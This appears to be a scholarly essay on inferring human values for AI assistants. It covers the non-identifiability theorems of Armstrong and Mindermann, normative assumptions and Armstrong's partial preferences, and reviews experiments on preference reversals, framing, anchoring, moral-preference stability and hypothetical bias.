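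Even a complete table of a person's choices doesn't show which ones are mistakes. Suppose Anna turns down a 5 a.m. flight when the assistant suggests it in the afternoon, but books the same flight when she sees it advertised late at night. The assistant can predict both decisions perfectly, but to help her it also has to know which one to disregard.

A perfectly accurate model of Anna would only let the assistant copy her, mistakes included. To do better than she does, the assistant needs a model of her errors, which Christiano considers the main part of the problem. Predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, can't settle which error model is right, because any two that fit the table predict equally well. He expects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be as hard as describing their behaviour completely. He also thinks a principled answer to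 what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to maximise.

He makes an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Designing a city or running a company probably doesn't qualify.

### Planners and rewards

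In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove theorems about this difficulty. They describe a person as a pair of a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which is the process, including its biases, that turns what the person wants into what they do or say. A pair fits when *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the person's complete behaviour. The learner already knows π and the environment perfectly, so it can learn nothing more by watching.

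Suppose someone offers Anna tea or coffee and she answers "tea". The obvious explanation is that she wants tea and says what she wants. The table lists four other combinations of a preference and a way of answering that fit her answer equally well, and shows what an assistant would do if it took each one as a guide to her wishes.

| What Anna wants | How she decides what to say | What the assistant would do |
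|---|---|---|
| Tea | She picks what she wants | Serve tea |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants | Anything |
| To act exactly as she does | She does whatever is most rewarding at that moment | Keep her acting as she does |
| To act in any way except as she does | She does whatever is least rewarding at that moment | Make her act differently |
| Coffee | She picks the opposite of what she wants | Serve coffee |

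Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. In the first, the reward is always zero, and the planner outputs Anna's actual behaviour whatever reward function it receives. In the second, the reward is 1 when she does what she would in fact do and 0 otherwise, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The third puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward from the second.

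The last row likewise negates both the planner and the reward function in the obvious explanation. For any planner *p*, the opposite planner −*p* treats a reward function *R* as *p* would treat −*R*. If the pair (*p*, *R*) fits Anna's behaviour, so does (−*p*, −*R*), because the two minus signs cancel.

These pairs are special cases of a general theorem that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the behaviour. So Anna's answer of "tea" is consistent with her wanting tea, coffee, or salt water.

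Asking more questions doesn't help. If the assistant asks, "Do you really like tea better?" and she says yes, the planner in the last row also produces a yes, because it always produces the opposite of the answer that would serve her. If she smiles at the tea and pushes the coffee away, the planner by assumption produces that behaviour too. Changing the environment doesn't necessarily help either, although it can resolve much of the ambiguity when a learner knows that the person acts optimally.

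Minimizing the worst-case regret doesn't help either. If the learner rules out no planners, every reward function remains possible. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst regret that any behaviour could produce under any reward function. Minimax regret worked in the earlier example with three flights because the assistant knew that each flight's value lay within a limited range.

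### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The explanations in the lower rows of the table look contrived, so we might expect this rule to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. The argument has three steps:

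1. Any pair that fits Anna's behaviour is enough to generate that behaviour, because a program can run the planner on the reward function. A program for her behaviour therefore needs to be only slightly longer than one for the simplest pair.
2. Each degenerate pair needs only a few more instructions than the behaviour itself. For example, one of them consists of a reward of zero and the instruction to output the behaviour regardless.
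3. So the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

The argument holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as putting a minus sign in front of a function. Someone could design a language where it fails, in which the single character "0" stands for the right pair and everything else takes millions of characters.

Preferring simpler explanations does even less to rule out the reversed pair, since reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs. Engineers use such a pair when they describe a driver as minimising costs, because costs are rewards with the sign changed and the planner looks for the lowest number instead of the highest. The description misleads only if someone reads the costs as things the driver wants.

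Several obvious fixes fail. If the measure of complexity also counts running time, the pair with no wants still does as well, because it takes about as long to run as the behaviour itself. The other two degenerate pairs also survive if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function has no effect, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost trivial. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but the learner could then use one kind of degenerate explanation in half of all situations and another in the rest.

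### Could the right explanation still be the simplest?

The three steps show that bad explanations are nearly as simple as the best one, but not that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the bad ones. The shortest program that generates Anna's behaviour may do so by representing her goals and how she pursues them. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program plus something extra, which would make them slightly longer.

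Knowing that a degenerate pair is "nearly as simple" as the reasonable pair doesn't establish which is more likely. Under a common form of simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so if the two pairs differ by 20 bits, the shorter one is about a million times more likely.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex, and they give three arguments. First, a reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of those buyers has to include that difference. Second, people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, so any particular account contains choices that behaviour alone doesn't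 settle. Third, philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple method of inferring preferences from behaviour.

None of this shows that the reasonable pair is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. The pair might be very complex and still be the shortest, if human behaviour is at least that complex. A program that contains more information also isn't always longer. The laws of physics and the universe's initial state together specify what would have happened if things had gone differently, which a list of every event does not, yet they may still be the shortest way to generate that list. The lack of a simple method isn't decisive either. Physicists haven't found a complete theory of the universe, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide in physics.

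The comparison with physics also suggests that the argument proves too much. A degenerate theory of the universe could start from nothing and have one law, that everything that happens will happen. This theory is easy to build from a list of all events, just as the degenerate pairs are easy to build from Anna's behaviour. If Occam's razor nevertheless works in physics, it might also work for preferences.

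*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short follow-up to the paper, explains why the two cases differ. A theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts would make the same predictions as Einstein's, so it hardly matters which we use. But two accounts of a person's preferences that predict the same behaviour can lead to very different results when a machine maximises those preferences. The post also claims that the simplest account of human behaviour is that people are always fully rational. A reader comments that this account implies that a friend who gets drunk and knocks over a dresser meant to do it.

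This reply is only partly convincing. Physicists also use their theories to work out what would have happened under other conditions, and the degenerate law gives useless answers to such questions. So they too need the right division into parts, not just correct predictions. The difference in stakes shows why finding the right preferences matters, but it doesn't show that the simplest account will be wrong.

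A better defence of Armstrong and Mindermann is that the reasonable pair has to generate both Anna's behaviour and an account of where she goes wrong. Unless a short calculation can produce that account from the behaviour, the pair should be longer than a program for the behaviour alone. But if the shortest program for the behaviour already computes it from her goals and planning, the account adds almost no length. So this defence depends on the point in dispute.

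The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. Even if the reasonable pair is the simplest, its opposite differs only by two minus signs, and how much those add to the program's length depends on the programming language. It is also doubtful that a brain divides into a planner and a reward function. The shortest description of Anna might contain dozens of interacting parts, such as habits, moods and ideals. Someone would then have to decide which parts the assistant should serve and which it should help her overcome, and program length is a poor guide to that decision.

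The conjecture remains open, but this does not affect the theorems about which pairs fit. Relying on simplicity alone means assuming, without proof, that the shortest description of a person also separates their values from their errors in the way that people would endorse.

### Taking people at their word

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about a person's rewards or planner that nobody can derive from observation alone. They connect this with David Hume's point that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be. People must already share such assumptions, because they judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree.

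One could assume that the process inside a person's head shows what they want. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a full house at poker and bets against Bob, who is acting as if his cards are even better. She may want his money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and the bet fits both. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calculates from her cards or from Bob's manner, as long as its variables mean what their names suggest. With a human brain, someone would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

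Preference elicitation relies on the more familiar assumption that a sincere answer is evidence of what the person values. Zilberstein and colleagues adopted a form of it when they assumed each choice about heart transplants was correct to within δ. The assumption is normative because it concerns which part of a person's behaviour shows what they want, and the behaviour alone can't establish that.

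Assuming that people's stated preferences are evidence of what they value greatly narrows down what their values could be. Under this assumption, when Anna says she would rather have tea, her answer is evidence that tea is worth more to her than coffee. This conflicts with explanations in which she wants nothing or wants coffee, and with those in which she cares only about how she acts, because her answer is about the drink. The standard gamble relies on the same assumption.

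The assistant also uses the assumption to judge the rest of her behaviour. For example, she says she prefers trains but books flights. She may value train travel and book flights by mistake, perhaps out of a habit of picking the lowest price on the screen, or she may value flying and be wrong about her own preference, perhaps because she has a flattering picture of herself. Both explanations fit every booking and every answer, so the assistant's choice between them comes from the assumption, not from the data.

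The assumption can fail in several ways. To tell which answers are sincere, the assistant already has to know something about Anna's planner. She may have said "tea" because her host had already put the kettle on. If the assistant asks whether she was being polite, that answer may also be polite.

Systematic errors in sincere answers are harder to deal with. Suppose Anna always underestimates how much an early start will tire her. An assistant that takes her answers as the standard may be better than she is at getting her what she says she wants, but it can't discover this error because it has nothing to check her answers against. It could also count her complaints at the airport as evidence, but then it would have to assume how much weight to give them. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that a person's own verdict can settle such matters, because even the order of the questions can change it.

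An assistant that can influence Anna's answers creates another problem. If it shows her flattering pictures of early flights until she sincerely says she likes them, her new answer counts as evidence of her values under the assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar case in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. In their framework, the purchases fit both a pair in which people now want the products and a pair in which the system has overridden what they wanted. To prefer the second, the assistant needs a rule about which kinds of influence make an answer worthless as evidence.

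The extreme alternatives, such as Anna secretly wanting coffee, are unlikely to mislead a designer who has thought about the problem, but less extreme ones could. A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a man who drinks coffee every morning but might, on reflection, prefer not to need it. A system that treats his coffee drinking as a mistake helps him drink less. The man also avoids heroin, but if he tried it, he would act as if he wanted more. A system that treats his avoidance as the mistake concludes that he wants heroin. Both systems assume that he sometimes acts against his own wishes, and they disagree only about when. A sincere "no" if offered heroin would favour the first system, but only because we trust what he says now over what he would say after trying it.

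Later formal work examines how wrong an assumption about the planner can be before it makes the inferred values wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the exact conditions under which each standard model of behaviour still works when the person doesn't fit it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the study of invariances to people whose discount rate varies with the delay. Such a person might prefer 110 euros in 31 days to 100 in 30, but 100 today to 110 tomorrow. A learner that assumes a constant discount rate can't fit both choices, whatever it estimates money is worth to them.

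According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it will never be realistic to remove ambiguity and wrong assumptions completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Christiano makes a similar exception, which may cover booking flights but doesn't cover managing Anna's affairs for decades.

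## How stable and how truthful answers to hypothetical questions are

Treating Anna's sincere answers as evidence of her values assumes that she has a preference before the assistant asks about it, and that what she says about an imagined case matches what she would choose if the case were real. Psychologists and economists have tested both assumptions since the early 1970s, mostly with gambles, consumer goods and moral dilemmas.

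A preference is *constructed* if the person works it out in response to a question instead of recalling it. This is harmless if every sensible way of asking leads to the same result. But if two ways of asking lead to opposite results, the assistant can't treat either answer as a simple report of what Anna already wanted.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both were worth just under $4 on average. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

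If a single utility function determines both answers, people should ask a higher price for the bet they chose. But 127 of the 173 students asked more for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran two more experiments, one with buying prices and one in which 14 students played the bets for money.

| Price | Payoffs | Reversals after choosing the safer bet | Reversals after choosing the riskier bet |
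|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

The students in the first experiment rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and they rated choices they later reversed as highly as the others, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people process the same information differently in the two tasks. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually too little. A choice between two bets has no such natural starting point, so the amount they could win matters less.

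The students who played for money gave each answer three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic later interviewed one who had chosen the safer bet all three times. He had priced it at 400 points each time, and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with his answers. If the prices show what the bets are worth to him, he should be willing to buy the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one and sell that for 400. He would then have no bet and 150 fewer points. People usually defend transitivity by pointing to this kind of loss.

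*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by the same two psychologists, found reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino, so the effect is not limited to students in a laboratory.

Preference reversals persisted with real payoffs, although economists had suspected that they would disappear in a properly run experiment. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, designed their experiment "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but found that the reversal rate among people who had chosen the safer bet rose from 56 per cent without real payoffs to 70 per cent with them. The rise may not mean that money made people less consistent, because the payoffs also changed how many people chose the safer bet.

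Changing the task does more to reduce preference reversals. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found that people reversed themselves less often when both tasks were choices than when they had to name prices. Reversals also fell when people valued the bets in a market with others. Collins and James (2015) point out that the market task replaced an individual decision with a market one, so the improvement doesn't show that the same people had become more consistent about the original questions.

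Anna's assistant could avoid most of these reversals by asking her only to choose between options. Its data would then look more consistent, but it would never learn that her prices imply a different ranking. The reversals would return when it needed a price, for example to decide how much extra it may pay for a direct flight.

### Wording and arbitrary numbers

People's answers can change with the wording of a question even when the options stay the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. A second group was offered the same programmes, but was told that 400 people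 would die under the first, while the second had a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

If the two groups were alike, changing the wording would have altered the choice of at least half the people. Many Labs, a large replication project, found the effect again in 2014, at roughly half its original size.

The two descriptions may not mean quite the same thing to readers. David Mandel, in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), found that most people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. When he added "exactly", the effect vanished. If this explains the original result, people may have had stable preferences about different imagined outcomes. Short questions would still be a problem, because an assistant that leaves out a detail can't tell how Anna has filled it in.

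Numbers in a question can influence the answer even when they carry no information. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments on the effect of such *anchors*. In the best known, business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers, treated them as a price in dollars, and said whether they would pay that much for each of several products. They then stated the most they would pay. The class had 55 students, according to Dan Ariely's account in HuffPost, *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand*.

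According to *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth offered $8.64 on average for a bottle of Côtes du Rhône, while those in the highest fifth offered $27.91. Since the numbers have nothing to do with taste in wine, the same student could presumably have offered either sum.

Once people have put a value on one item, they value others sensibly in relation to it, asking more for a better version or a larger amount. The word "coherent" in the title refers to this pattern. Ariely and colleagues call the order an illusion because it looks as if stable preferences had produced it. They also found that experience with a product didn't weaken the effect of the anchor.

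Suppose the assistant first asks Anna whether she would pay 90 euros to avoid a change of planes. She says no, but settles on 70. She finds an early start half as bad, so she would pay 35 to avoid one. If the first question had mentioned 20 euros, she might have settled on 30 and 15. In both cases she treats a change as twice as bad as an early start, and her later answers will fit that ratio. The two sets of answers are equally consistent, so the assistant can't work out by checking her answers against one another whether avoiding a change is worth 30 euros or 70 to her.

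Later experiments suggest that the effect is less reliable than the wine prices imply. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List, 2014) repeated one of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2020) asked a large sample whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a plainly random price, and found that this anchor had no clear effect on valuations. An assistant should still avoid suggesting a figure before it asks for one, but the evidence doesn't show that everyone's valuations can be moved as far as the business students' were.

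### The same question on another day

Reversals, frames and anchors all involve some change in the question, but Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated the same questions in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants saw two fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated pairs.

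In the larger of their two studies, three of the repeated pairs were easy. Over 99 per cent of the answers favoured the same patient, and individuals almost never changed their minds. The other three divided the participants. One offered a choice between:

- an underweight patient with one elderly dependant and five years on the waiting list, who would gain ten years of life and be able to work 20 hours a week;
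- an obese patient with no dependants and three years on the waiting list, who would gain 20 years of life and be able to work 40 hours a week.

On pairs like this, people gave their less common answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 participants answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

Accidental choices can't explain much of this, because a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and for the repeated pairs they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. Haste doesn't explain it either. On the pair above, people took longer on average when they gave their less usual answer (13.7 seconds) than when they gave their usual one (9.1 seconds).

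The best predictor of whether participants changed their answers was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, scored the patients with those weights, and found that participants changed their answers more often when the two scores were close. So many of the inconsistent answers concern patients whose claims the participant considers nearly equal. A Boltzmann-rational person with fixed values would behave in much the same way, so these results, taken alone, are compatible with a stable utility function and imperfect answers.

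But a second analysis is more concerning. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 83 per cent of the pairs, while models of different people, each fitted to all of one person's sessions, agreed on 78 per cent. Some disagreement is inevitable because sixty answers are few for fitting a model, but the session models agreed on 89 per cent of the pairs when the researchers simulated people who always followed one fixed rule. An assistant that questioned someone in a single session would therefore capture some of what distinguishes that person's choices from other people's, along with some variation specific to that day.

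Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with more people and eight features per patient. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. They changed their answers between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and most often when each patient was better than the other on several features.

The researchers also looked for lasting changes. Models fitted to two sessions tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Predictions were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were least consistent in both their answers and their models than for the 147 most consistent people. A model fitted to an early session also tended to do worse on later questions from the less consistent group.

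A single stability score would hide this difference between noise and change. If Anna chooses patient A in five sessions and patient B in the next five, she gets the same score as someone who switches back and forth at random. Averaging works well for the random switcher's answers, but averaging Anna's would give a view she may have abandoned as much weight as her current one.

Participants with more stable answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would mean their early answers were more careful, or practice may have shown them what mattered, which would make their later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include the reasons for the change.

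Interviews provide some of the reasons why answers change. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several people changed their minds about a patient characteristic while explaining their view of it. As soon as the interviewer asked why, two changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count. Another began to treat working hours as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Some participants wanted more information and said it might change their decision, so they could give inconsistent answers just by making different assumptions on different days.

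Asking Anna for her reasons could therefore help the assistant understand a change, but it could also cause one. Giving more weight to slower answers isn't a simple remedy either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favours models that treat longer deliberation as better evidence of what a person wants. This is plausible for a quick and a careful answer to the same easy question. In the kidney studies, though, people were slowest where they were least consistent, so a rule that weighted answers only by how long they took would rely most on the least repeatable ones.

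### When neither option is better

All these studies required participants to pick a patient, even if they had no preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to say which is better, because liberty and security are good in such different ways. Values that a person can't put on a common scale are *incommensurable*. They can produce a *preferential gap*, in which the person prefers neither option but doesn't find them equally good.

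Philosophers distinguish a gap from a tie by asking whether making one option slightly better would settle the choice. Suppose Anna can't say whether she should attend her oldest friend's wedding or her daughter's only school concert, which are on the same day. If the two were exactly equal in value, a free hotel room at the wedding would settle it, but she would probably find the offer irrelevant.

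No utility function can represent this. It would have to give the wedding and the concert the same number, since Anna prefers neither, and the concert and the wedding with the free room the same number, for the same reason. The wedding would then be worth the same with or without the room, although she would rather have the room. One alternative is to score each option separately for friendship, family and money, and to conclude that Anna prefers one option to another only if it scores at least as high on all three and higher on at least one. This keeps her preference for the free room and leaves the wedding and the concert unranked.

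Such gaps appear even in experiments with money. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people rank gambles or decline to rank them. About 40 per cent left some pairs unranked, though not often. When they had to choose, their choices became less consistent. Gaps like these may also cause some of the wavering in the kidney studies.

An assistant can make serious mistakes if it treats a gap in someone's preferences as a tie. If Anna picks the concert one week and the wedding the next, a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational errors concludes that the two are nearly equal in value. It may then choose between them based on a ten-euro difference in train fares. The "too close to call" option in the heart transplant study is ambiguous in the same way, because someone could use it for two policies that seemed equally good or for two that they couldn't compare.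 If Anna had a separate option, "I can't compare these", the assistant would know to leave the decision to her.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests modelling such decisions in three steps. The person first evaluates the options by each relevant value, such as loyalty to a friend or duty to a child. They then weigh these evaluations against one another where they are willing to, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they choose. On this view, preferences come from values and reasons, so a list of preferences doesn't show what the person would do when a new reason applies. This would explain why the interviewed participants could change a preference by thinking about why they held it.

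### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong accepts that people's preferences are incomplete, changeable and contradictory, and he tries to build a utility function from them anyway. He starts from the *partial preference*, a judgement that someone makes within a mental model that covers a few features of the world and leaves the rest unspecified. In an example from *One-step hypothetical preferences*, someone gossiping about friends might compare an affair that another friend knows about with the same affair when that friend has a false belief about it. A person who values honesty judges the second case worse.

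In the formal version, a model contains variables, and a state fixes the values of some of them. A judgement compares two sets of states and returns a number. The sign shows which set is better, and the size, or intensity, shows how much it matters. Armstrong admits that intensity is difficult to define. He doesn't assume that people have judgements for all pairs of states.

At any moment, a person is using at most a few of these models. Anna isn't thinking about her musical taste while she packs, but a question would bring it to mind at once. Armstrong therefore defines her preferences partly by what brief interventions, such as a friend's question or a news item, would make her think. She needn't answer, because the preference is the judgement she makes in her head. Each possible intervention leads to some model and some judgement, and the learner tries to find the complete list of these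 pairs.

Nobody could carry out all the interventions, so the learner has to estimate most of the results. Armstrong counts an intervention only if it is the first within a set period, such as a week. He wants reactions as close as possible to the person's unprepared response, so that an AI system has little chance to shape the values it is supposed to learn.

*One-step hypotheticals* are interventions that raise an issue the person has never considered, such as whether a tribe of Neanderthals discovered today should have human rights. The aim is to learn what the person thinks when they first meet the problem, not what they would conclude if they were wiser.

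A reader asked whether these questions would reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, which they would later defend to seem consistent. Armstrong replied that he expected "a bit of both". He thinks the answers will contradict one another, depending on wording and timing, more than answers to familiar questions do. But he doesn't expect them to be random, and he treats the pattern of contradictions as information about the person.

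### What a learner can infer from contradictions

The experiments support Armstrong's claim that contradictions have a pattern. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, people who had chosen the safer bet reversed themselves 83 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who had chosen the riskier bet. People changed their minds about kidney patients mostly when the decision was close. A learner could use both patterns to predict what someone will say.

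Whether the learner could also work out what people value depends on why their answers contradict each other. If Anna wavers between two patients because their claims seem nearly equal to her, her inconsistency is useful because it shows that ranking them in the wrong order would matter little.

Preference reversals are less helpful. Suppose Anna chooses the safer of two bets but puts a higher price on the riskier one. The learner could infer that her choice shows what she wants and that large prizes lead her to set prices too high. It could equally infer that her price is right and that she gives too little weight to the size of the prize when choosing. Both accounts fit everything she has said, so the learner needs a normative assumption to choose between them.

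A learner can average over many versions of a question instead of picking one, but the average depends on which versions it includes. Suppose Anna always prices a bottle of wine at 10 dollars plus a fifth of the last number she heard. If the learner tries numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100, her average price is 20 dollars. If it tries numbers between 0 and 50, the average is 15 dollars. No list of numbers is the natural one to use, so the average reflects the learner's choice of questions as well as Anna's taste in wine.

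The same difficulty arises with Armstrong's Neanderthals, where more is at stake. Anna may think of the tribe as a small nation when asked about voting, and favour full rights. If the question is about diseases that tourists could bring, she may think of a protected species and favour isolation. The learner can record both reactions and how strongly she feels them, but to combine them into one utility function, it also has to decide how much weight to give each way of thinking about the case. If it adds up reactions to all possible questions, ten ways of asking about disease will outweigh two ways of asking about votes, even if all ten express the same concern. Grouping similar questions would help, but someone has to decide which questions are similar.

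One worry is that people will defend their first reply. Armstrong answers that most of his interventions never take place, so they don't commit anyone to anything. That resolves the problem for his definition of a preference, but not for a real series of questions. Anna's assistant does ask its twenty questions one after another, and in the anchoring experiments an arbitrary first answer influenced later ones. Asking different people different questions first would reveal such an effect in a group, but it wouldn't show what Anna herself would have said if another question had come first.

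Another reader raised a more basic objection, doubting that anything in the mind is a preference. Suppose someone prefers an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow. Armstrong would call this a preference that depends on circumstances, such as what the person has recently eaten. The reader accepted this as an improvement, but worried that researchers keep finding conditions they had overlooked. Enough added conditions can make any sequence of choices consistent. The description is useful to an assistant only if it also predicts which fruit the person will want on the third day, which Armstrong's formalism doesn't guarantee.

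His reply is therefore most convincing for familiar questions, where people contradict themselves mostly on close decisions. He acknowledges that it is weakest for new questions, the ones a powerful system would most need to settle.

### What people say they would pay

A person can give the same hypothetical answer every time and still do something else when the choice is real. Economists have mostly studied this *hypothetical bias* by asking some people what they would pay for something and having others actually buy it. People in the first group don't have to spend any money, so we would expect them to name higher sums than the second group pays.

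*What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (John List and Craig Gallet, 2001) combined 29 such studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (James Murphy and colleagues, 2005) used only studies that obtained the real and hypothetical values in the same way. The median ratio of hypothetical to real values was 1.35, and a few very large ratios pushed the average well above that. *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt, 2020) found an average overstatement of 21 per cent across 77 studies of consumer goods.

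The gap is smaller for ordinary, inexpensive products than for expensive or specialised ones. It also tends to be larger for public goods, such as protecting a forest, though Murphy and colleagues considered their evidence for this weak. This fits the idea that people know roughly what they pay for things they buy often, and that some answers let them express approval without paying anything.

Researchers disagree about the best form of question. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they stated a sum. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that inferring what people would pay from their choices or rankings led to more overstatement than asking them directly. The two analyses covered different goods and methods, so neither gives an assistant a general rule.

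How much the bias matters to Anna's assistant depends on whether it inflates all her answers by the same proportion. Suppose she says she would pay 60 euros extra for a direct flight and 30 euros extra to go by train. If both sums are 20 per cent too high, the real ones are 50 and 25, and a direct flight is still worth twice as much to her as going by train. But if she likes to think of herself as someone who takes trains, she might overstate the sum for the train by a factor of three and the sum for the flight by 20 per cent. The real sums are then 50 and 10, and dividing both answers by the same number wouldn't correct the ratio between them.

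Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this bias. One, called *cheap talk*, is to tell people about hypothetical bias before asking the question. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor introduced it in 1999 and found that it brought hypothetical votes on donations into line with real ones. When List tried it at an auction of sports cards in 2001, it worked for ordinary collectors but not for experienced dealers.

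In a *certainty* correction, researchers ask people who say yes how sure they are, and count only those who are sure. Karen Blumenschein and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay Without Bias*, compared this correction with cheap talk, using a programme that helped people manage diabetes. Some participants could actually buy the programme, while others only said whether they would. Counting only the "definitely sure" answers removed the bias, while cheap talk had little effect.

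It also helps if people believe their answers will have consequences. In a Canadian experiment on paying for tree planting, Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau (2012) found that survey votes matched binding ones among people who thought the survey could influence policy. Anna's assistant has this advantage, because she knows it will use her answers about imagined trips to book real ones.

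None of these corrections addresses preferences that change with the form of the question. People still reversed their preferences between bets when the payoffs were real. Making a choice real gives Anna a reason to answer carefully, but it doesn't ensure that she has one stable answer.

### Imagined and real harm

Comparing imagined and real moral choices is harder, because researchers can't let participants kill anyone. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets, 2018) used electric shocks to mice as a substitute. Each participant stood in front of two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The researchers said that a machine would give the five mice a painful but harmless shock in 20 seconds, unless the participant pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually received a shock.

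Eighty-four per cent of the people who believed the decision was real pressed the button. In a separate group who only read about the situation, 66 per cent said they would. The people who only read about it were therefore about twice as likely to choose not to spare the five mice (34 per cent against 16).

The researchers had also given participants a set of traditional dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Their answers didn't predict who would press the button, although they predicted some of what people thought and felt about the decision. This failure to predict who would act is a more serious problem for an assistant than the difference between 66 and 84 per cent. An assistant could correct for a shift that was the same for everyone, but these answers did little to distinguish one person from another.

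Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene (2019) objected that the study used trolley dilemmas to forecast behaviour, which they were never meant to do, and that the dilemmas are most useful for studying how people think about moral questions. The dilemmas also involved human deaths, while the real decision concerned a brief shock to mice, so a person could reasonably apply different standards to them. The experiment is therefore better evidence against generalising from one kind of case to another than against asking people about the very case they will face. Learning a person's values from a few questions requires generalising in this way.

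In the mouse experiment, real stakes made people more willing to cause harm for a greater good. In *What We Say and What We Do* (2012), Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues studied harm for personal gain instead. Participants received money that they could keep or give up to spare another person electric shocks. They kept more when the money and the shocks were real than when they imagined the situation. The gap narrowed when the imagined version included more detail about the setting and what the participant stood to gain. A vivid question may therefore predict real choices better than a bare one, though it takes longer to read and its extra details could sway the answer.

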